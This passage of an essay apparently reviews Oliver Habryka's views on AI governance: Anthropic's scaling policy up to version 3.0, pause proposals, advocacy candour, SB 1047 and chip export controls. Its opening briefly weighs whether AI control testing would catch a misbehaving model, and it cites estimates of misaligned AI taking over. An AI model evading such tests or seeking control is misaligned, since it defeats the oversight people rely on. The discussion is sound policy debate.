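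Habryka had thought less about control than Greenblatt had, and expected it to be much harder. He doubted that a model capable of a thirtyfold speedup would get through adversarial testing without misbehaving badly, at least if testers could retrain it. He also expected plenty of evidence of misaligned AI within a few years, whatever the tests were like. He said that people who built such tests often had no answer when he asked what they would do after a model failed.

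They disagreed less about the missing ASL-4 rules, which both called an "IOU". Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would publish tests and reasonably specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided that no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, but worried that in the other 40% of cases the policy would already have persuaded many people to stop criticising Anthropic. He said that most people in AI safety already worked for AGI companies, and that in a few years his own refusal to endorse the policy might no longer matter. Greenblatt expected Anthropic's trust, its employees and outside testers to keep pressure on the company. In a later review of the dialogue he was more cynical, and wished he had said that companies probably won't pause on their own.

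Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, also wanted far more than RSPs. In late 2023 he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop advancing general AI capabilities, under global regulation, and might spend decades paused or taking small steps between pauses. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on the current path. Because most people did not share his views, he supported RSPs as a compromise with those who thought the danger was distant or manageable. He argued that agreeing that some conditions would justify a pause could lead to regulation later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

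Several readers objected that a compromise can do harm if people mistake it for a solution. One worried that governments would copy the policies and let companies continue until somebody proved a model dangerous, instead of requiring companies to prove it safe. Karnofsky had already written in the post that RSPs alone were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. His position, like Hubinger's, therefore depended on governments acting.

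### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic gave up the original commitment on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the company had promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Even under those versions, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to cross the thresholds first unless its competitors have committed to hold back.

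Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review of the reports. It also recommends safeguards for the whole industry and sets out separate commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by 8 July. Habryka commented at length on version 3.0, but there are no known comments from him on those four revisions.

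He thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do, and that the company was right to drop it and should never have published it. He also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, often when he complained that the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and argued for the change. In Habryka's experience, Karnofsky had always described the policy as a weaker commitment.

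Hubinger answered that he had only ever said the policy made its conditions clear, and that Anthropic had since changed them. He added that his hopes for RSPs had depended on governments turning them into law, which now seemed extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Habryka called Anthropic's promise nearly empty in 2023 and accused the company of abandoning it in 2026, but the two complaints are about different things. In 2023 he was criticising the text, which Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise. In 2026 his evidence was mainly what employees had said about the text, including their scorn for people who doubted that it would hold. He argued that these assurances had helped the company by making it socially acceptable for safety-minded people to work there. Karnofsky said he could not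 recall hearing such promises himself and had seen few specific examples of who had relied on them. Habryka's account of his own conversations partly fills that gap, though other people cannot easily check it.

### The form of slowdown Habryka favours

In the same discussion, Habryka said that Anthropic should stop scaling and put its efforts into arguing for a pause. He did not want the RSP to be its reason for stopping, because he thought it would then look to others as if Anthropic had put itself out of the race with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. A company that stops because it thinks the race is too dangerous can ask its rivals and governments to act for the same reason.

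He does not seem to think a halt by one lab would be enough. In a companion comment, evidently also his, he wrote that in 2023 he had wanted policymakers to slow AI directly, mainly by limiting the computing power companies could use to train a model. In another comment in the exchange, probably his too, the writer said that a short pause in the previous few years would not have been useful in itself, but that they would have supported one because it would have made later pauses much more likely. The writer thought the ideal time to halt would be when AI reached roughly the capabilities they expected in early 2027, but that the world was nowhere near coordinating a global pause within a year.

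This is the closest thing to a view from Habryka on the best-known pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Staff at AI labs published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. No record has turned up of Habryka signing or commenting on any of the three, though he may have done so.

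### Whether a partial pause helps the least careful

Karnofsky wanted a global pause but was unsure about a partial one, which some developers could escape. One reader of his 2023 post said the three leading labs all seemed to take the danger seriously, and worried that people who cared less might overtake them if those labs slowed down. By 2026 some safety researchers had gone further, including one who posts as davidad, who argued that a multilateral agreement was no longer plausible and that racing was now the right move.

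The strength of this objection depends on how much the labs differ and how much a delay helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 60% chance of reaching AGI first and would then cause a catastrophe with 30% probability, while its rival has a 40% chance and would cause one with 50% probability. The total risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 38%. If the careful lab pauses and its chance of reaching AGI first falls to 20%, the risk rises to 46%. But if the pause also delays AGI, and the extra time cuts each lab's risk by a fifth, the total falls to about 37%, slightly lower than without the pause. If both labs were equally dangerous, it wouldn't matter which one led, and any delay would help. Habryka might therefore worry less about losing the lead than Anthropic's supporters do, because he doubts that anyone can tell which lab's leaders are trustworthy and he puts a high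 value on time.

Habryka does not appear to have answered the objection in these terms. In his conversation with Soares, he relied instead on the possibility that the labs' leaders would welcome being stopped together. He gave about a 35% chance that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would say so within two years. He gave a 30% chance that, after much argument, all three would publicly press a button that would halt direct work on AGI and shift the world to cognitive enhancement first.

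Soares expected them to say "but china" instead. He thought people who ignore the first signs of danger soon stop noticing them, and that a leader put in charge of a single worldwide project would probably feel lucky to be the careful one and carry on. He was also wary of any pause the labs designed. He expected catastrophe if they all stopped, agreed on conditions for continuing and then followed their chosen route to AGI. He thought a pause would help only if something like uploading succeeded before it ended.

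## Regulation, SB 1047 and political advocacy

In late 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", a post that accused people in its own field of hiding their real beliefs about the dangers of AI from policymakers. Habryka and Olivia Jimenez discussed the accusation soon afterwards in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023). Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and had since moved to Washington, disliked the words "lying" and "cowardice" but agreed that people who keep quiet about their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest.

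### Candour and secrecy in Washington

Jimenez had once made a similar complaint to Conjecture's, but working near government had made her more sympathetic to the people Conjecture accused. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they brought up existential risk. It also takes a long time to connect "AI might take over" to the policy on an official's desk. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and move on to something easier to explain and still true, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

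She thought this gave officials the wrong idea of what the speaker considers important and hid how worried the speaker is. A speech about balancing innovation and safety may contain nothing false, but it doesn't sound like it comes from someone who thinks everybody might die. Jimenez doubted that officials who mentioned catastrophic risk in press releases really believed in a 10% chance of doom.

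Habryka objected to people who asked others not to mention their beliefs or their ties to effective altruism. He didn't object to people who found the subject hard to explain, as he did with contractors, some of whom thought he ran a web start-up. His example of evasion was Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND. When a senator raised "apocalyptic risks" from AI and asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, Matheny answered that he didn't know. Habryka thought this was close to deception, though "I don't know" can also be an honest answer to such a question.

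Habryka had heard from many effective altruists in Washington that members of the movement recruited one another into important policy jobs, asked recruits to play down their connections, and punished people who talked about those connections. Outside Washington, a few people in AI governance had asked Jimenez to downplay their friendship. Habryka accepted secrecy where the public would react very unreasonably, as with dissidents under a dictatorship or gay people in a hostile society. He did not think people were justified in keeping secrets just because they believed the suspicions about them were false.

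The collapse of FTX had made him stricter. After a fraud of that size, he said, the movement had lost its "conspiracy license", because the public now had good reason to ask who knew whom. Bankman-Fried had also lobbied effectively. People Habryka considered well informed had told him that FTX was less than a year from something like a government-backed monopoly on derivatives trading. Habryka saw some difference between Bankman-Fried's methods and those of other effective altruists in politics, but not enough to tell them apart reliably. He feared that the public would one day discover a close-knit group with a strong ideology inside the US and British governments and react as Americans did to suspected communists in the McCarthy era.

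Habryka also thought that avoiding public discussion of extinction had wasted time. He said that for about five years, people in AI governance had been the loudest in telling others not to talk about it publicly. In 2023 some people ignored them, and the results included the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Habryka thought these were what had moved policy. He guessed that they could have come at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already interested.

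He admitted there was another explanation, that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT. Jimenez and some readers leaned towards this. Habryka thought the collapse of FTX had freed people to speak by weakening the movement's cautious consensus, but FTX failed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the timing can't settle the question.

He proposed that someone publish a detailed account of the movement's policy work in Washington that named people and organisations, ideally with an outside journalist to check it. He was glad that *Politico* had already written critically about the subject. He thought he had agreed to keep too many secrets to write the account himself, and he expected that writing it would make him a lot of enemies. Jimenez worried that publishing such an account might ruin good plans. One reader thought it would destroy trust within the community without building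 much trust outside it.

Neither speaker considered Conjecture a good messenger. Habryka said its co-founder Gabriel Alfour had recently pressed LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI, because they would make diplomacy with the labs harder. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture. Habryka still thought LessWrong was a good place for Conjecture's post. In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, where he and Habryka talked about civility and honesty, Alfour said this surprised him.

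### SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, the first American bill that would have put serious safety duties on frontier labs. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included damage of at least $500 million. The protocol had to specify when the developer would shut the model down and describe tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill also protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state's attorney general.

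Anthropic's position was "support if amended". Gold (2024) reported for Axios that the company did not support the bill as it stood that July but proposed changes. In a letter to the legislature, Anthropic asked California to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing precautions beforehand, and to drop a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. A LessWrong user who went through the letter in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* (2024) thought the first change would remove the bill's main way of preventing harm, the attorney general's power to sue over a bad safety plan before anything went wrong. The user acknowledged that this power could also let the state impose needless costs.

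One reader explained why liability may be too weak a deterrent. A company worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has good reason to prevent it. If its model causes $400 billion of damage, the company can pay for only an eightieth of it. A safeguard that made this larger disaster one percentage point less likely would be worth $4 billion to society but only $50 million to the company, which would refuse to pay more than that. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance, which might work if insurers could price the risk accurately and survive to pay the claims. Neither liability nor insurance does much about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

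Wiener amended the bill in August, partly on Anthropic's advice, and removed the oversight body. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). He thought that making every large developer adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it would be a major improvement. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk's xAI supported it. In *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, Scott Alexander counted Anthropic as an eventual supporter that had "dithered".

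Some LessWrong users were less forgiving. One accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken the bill and trying to kill it. Another pointed out that letters to the governor normally have "support" or "oppose" in the subject line, and that Amodei's had neither. A defender of the company denied that it had tried to kill the bill, and said it had tried to replace a strong version that could not become law with a weaker, viable one.

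Newsom vetoed even the weaker version in September 2024. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* quotes him objecting that the bill regulated models by size, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's compromise failed to win him over, but he might also have vetoed the stronger version.

No signed statement by Habryka about SB 1047 or Anthropic's part in it has been found, though he may have made one. His general views are a poor guide to what he thought of the bill, because he wanted limits on computing power and SB 1047 used it only to decide which developers had duties. People with similar fears disagreed about the bill. The LessWrong user who analysed Anthropic's letter was unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm.

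California legislators tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

### Export controls and LessWrong's part in politics

Habryka's most detailed recent policy opinion is about American limits on chip exports to China. In undated comments on his Lightcone Infrastructure profile, posted by June 2026, he wrote that he was more sceptical of these limits than most people in AI safety. He objected mainly to the argument that the United States must stay ahead. He thought people would see that it was bad if any other country tried to gather the world's best chips to build powerful AI as fast as possible, and that the same applied to the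 United States. He also thought that using this argument to justify the controls had seriously damaged diplomacy.

Supporters reply that a technical lead would help the United States negotiate a treaty to slow AI. Habryka called this argument "real but weak". He thought American leverage came mostly from economic sanctions and military power, which don't depend on having the best models. He also thought years of trying to win would make a later request to stop look suspicious, so the United States would have to make some sacrifice to prove that it was stopping too. He was less certain of another argument, that export controls encourage countries to build separate chip industries. Chip production now depends on a few bottlenecks, which governments could use to slow AI.

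Much of this depends on whether a treaty is possible. If it is, the damage to diplomacy could easily outweigh the benefits of the controls. If no treaty is coming, that damage matters less, and keeping chips from some competitors might slow the race a little.

His other recent comments are mostly about how people argue. When a LessWrong user wrote of "our opponents", Habryka replied that he felt "so much doom" at this adversarial attitude to public communication. He accepted that campaigners must sometimes assume the other side will never change its mind, and he had no alternative to offer. In a dispute over names, he called the campaign group Pause AI US "bad" but gave no reason there. No statement from him has been found on political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections.

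When a user asked in April 2025 why LessWrong didn't pay more attention to AI governance, Habryka disputed the premise. He guessed that about 15% of all submissions were about governance and outreach, then classified a sample of the posts about AI and found that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be. The user applied a narrower definition to the same sample and counted only 12 to 15%. These counts don't show whether Habryka thought more people should go into politics.

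Lightcone also does some political work for others. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, it designed the website of Deciding To Win, a dissenting group of Democrats who want their party to stop backing unpopular policies. Alexander seemed puzzled by the choice, and designing a website is weak evidence of anyone's politics.

### Whether advocates can afford to be candid

Habryka wants strong regulation but distrusts many of the people who lobby for it. These views are consistent because he objects to how those people lobby. His own route to influence is LessWrong. In its appeal on Manifund, Lightcone says the forum has had a large effect on policy debates, often without being cited, and gives the British government's response to Covid as an example. Uncited influence is also hard for the public to trace, though anyone can read the original posts.

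But publishing arguments is rarely enough to pass a bill. Advocates have to choose what to say in a short meeting, and they need allies who care about other things. SB 1047 had supporters in show business and three co-sponsoring organisations. The LessWrong user who analysed Anthropic's letter thought that one clause, on the prices companies could charge for computing power, was almost certainly included to please one of the co-sponsors, and wanted it removed. A bargain like this doesn't violate Habryka's standard, since anyone can read the clause in the bill, but it would if the allies had hidden from officials that they were working together.

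Readers of the 2023 dialogue suggested ways to be selective without being dishonest. One thought it was fine to help with policies that were only a side interest, as long as the policies weren't harmful and the person answered truthfully when asked why they were there. Another proposed that a listener who later learned everything the speaker believed should not be surprised. Jimenez similarly thought people could avoid bringing up effective altruism if they were honest when asked and didn't ask others to cover for them. Habryka wanted a much stronger reason before anyone actively hid a connection.

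One reader doubted that any of this mattered much in politics, where people already assume their opponents act in bad faith. Another recalled Habryka arguing that Washington does have rules. In this second-hand account, politicians could get away with failing to deliver a promised policy, but not with misrepresenting their affiliations. If that is right, hiding one's connections is a mistake even by the standards of people who expect some deception.

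The best evidence in the dialogue came from Jimenez, who thought *Politico*'s reporting had so far hardly obstructed the work of the people it exposed. This suggests that being open from the start would have done their work little harm. It is also some evidence against Habryka's fear of a violent backlash, at least as of 2023.

How candid an advocate needs to be may also depend on the request. An official who worries about fraud or cyberattacks can support a rule about safety reports without believing that AI might kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and has argued that only the unvarnished message could persuade governments to do something so drastic. Habryka wants governments to do something closer to this than to SB 53, so he has more to lose than most advocates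 if officials hear only the milder version.
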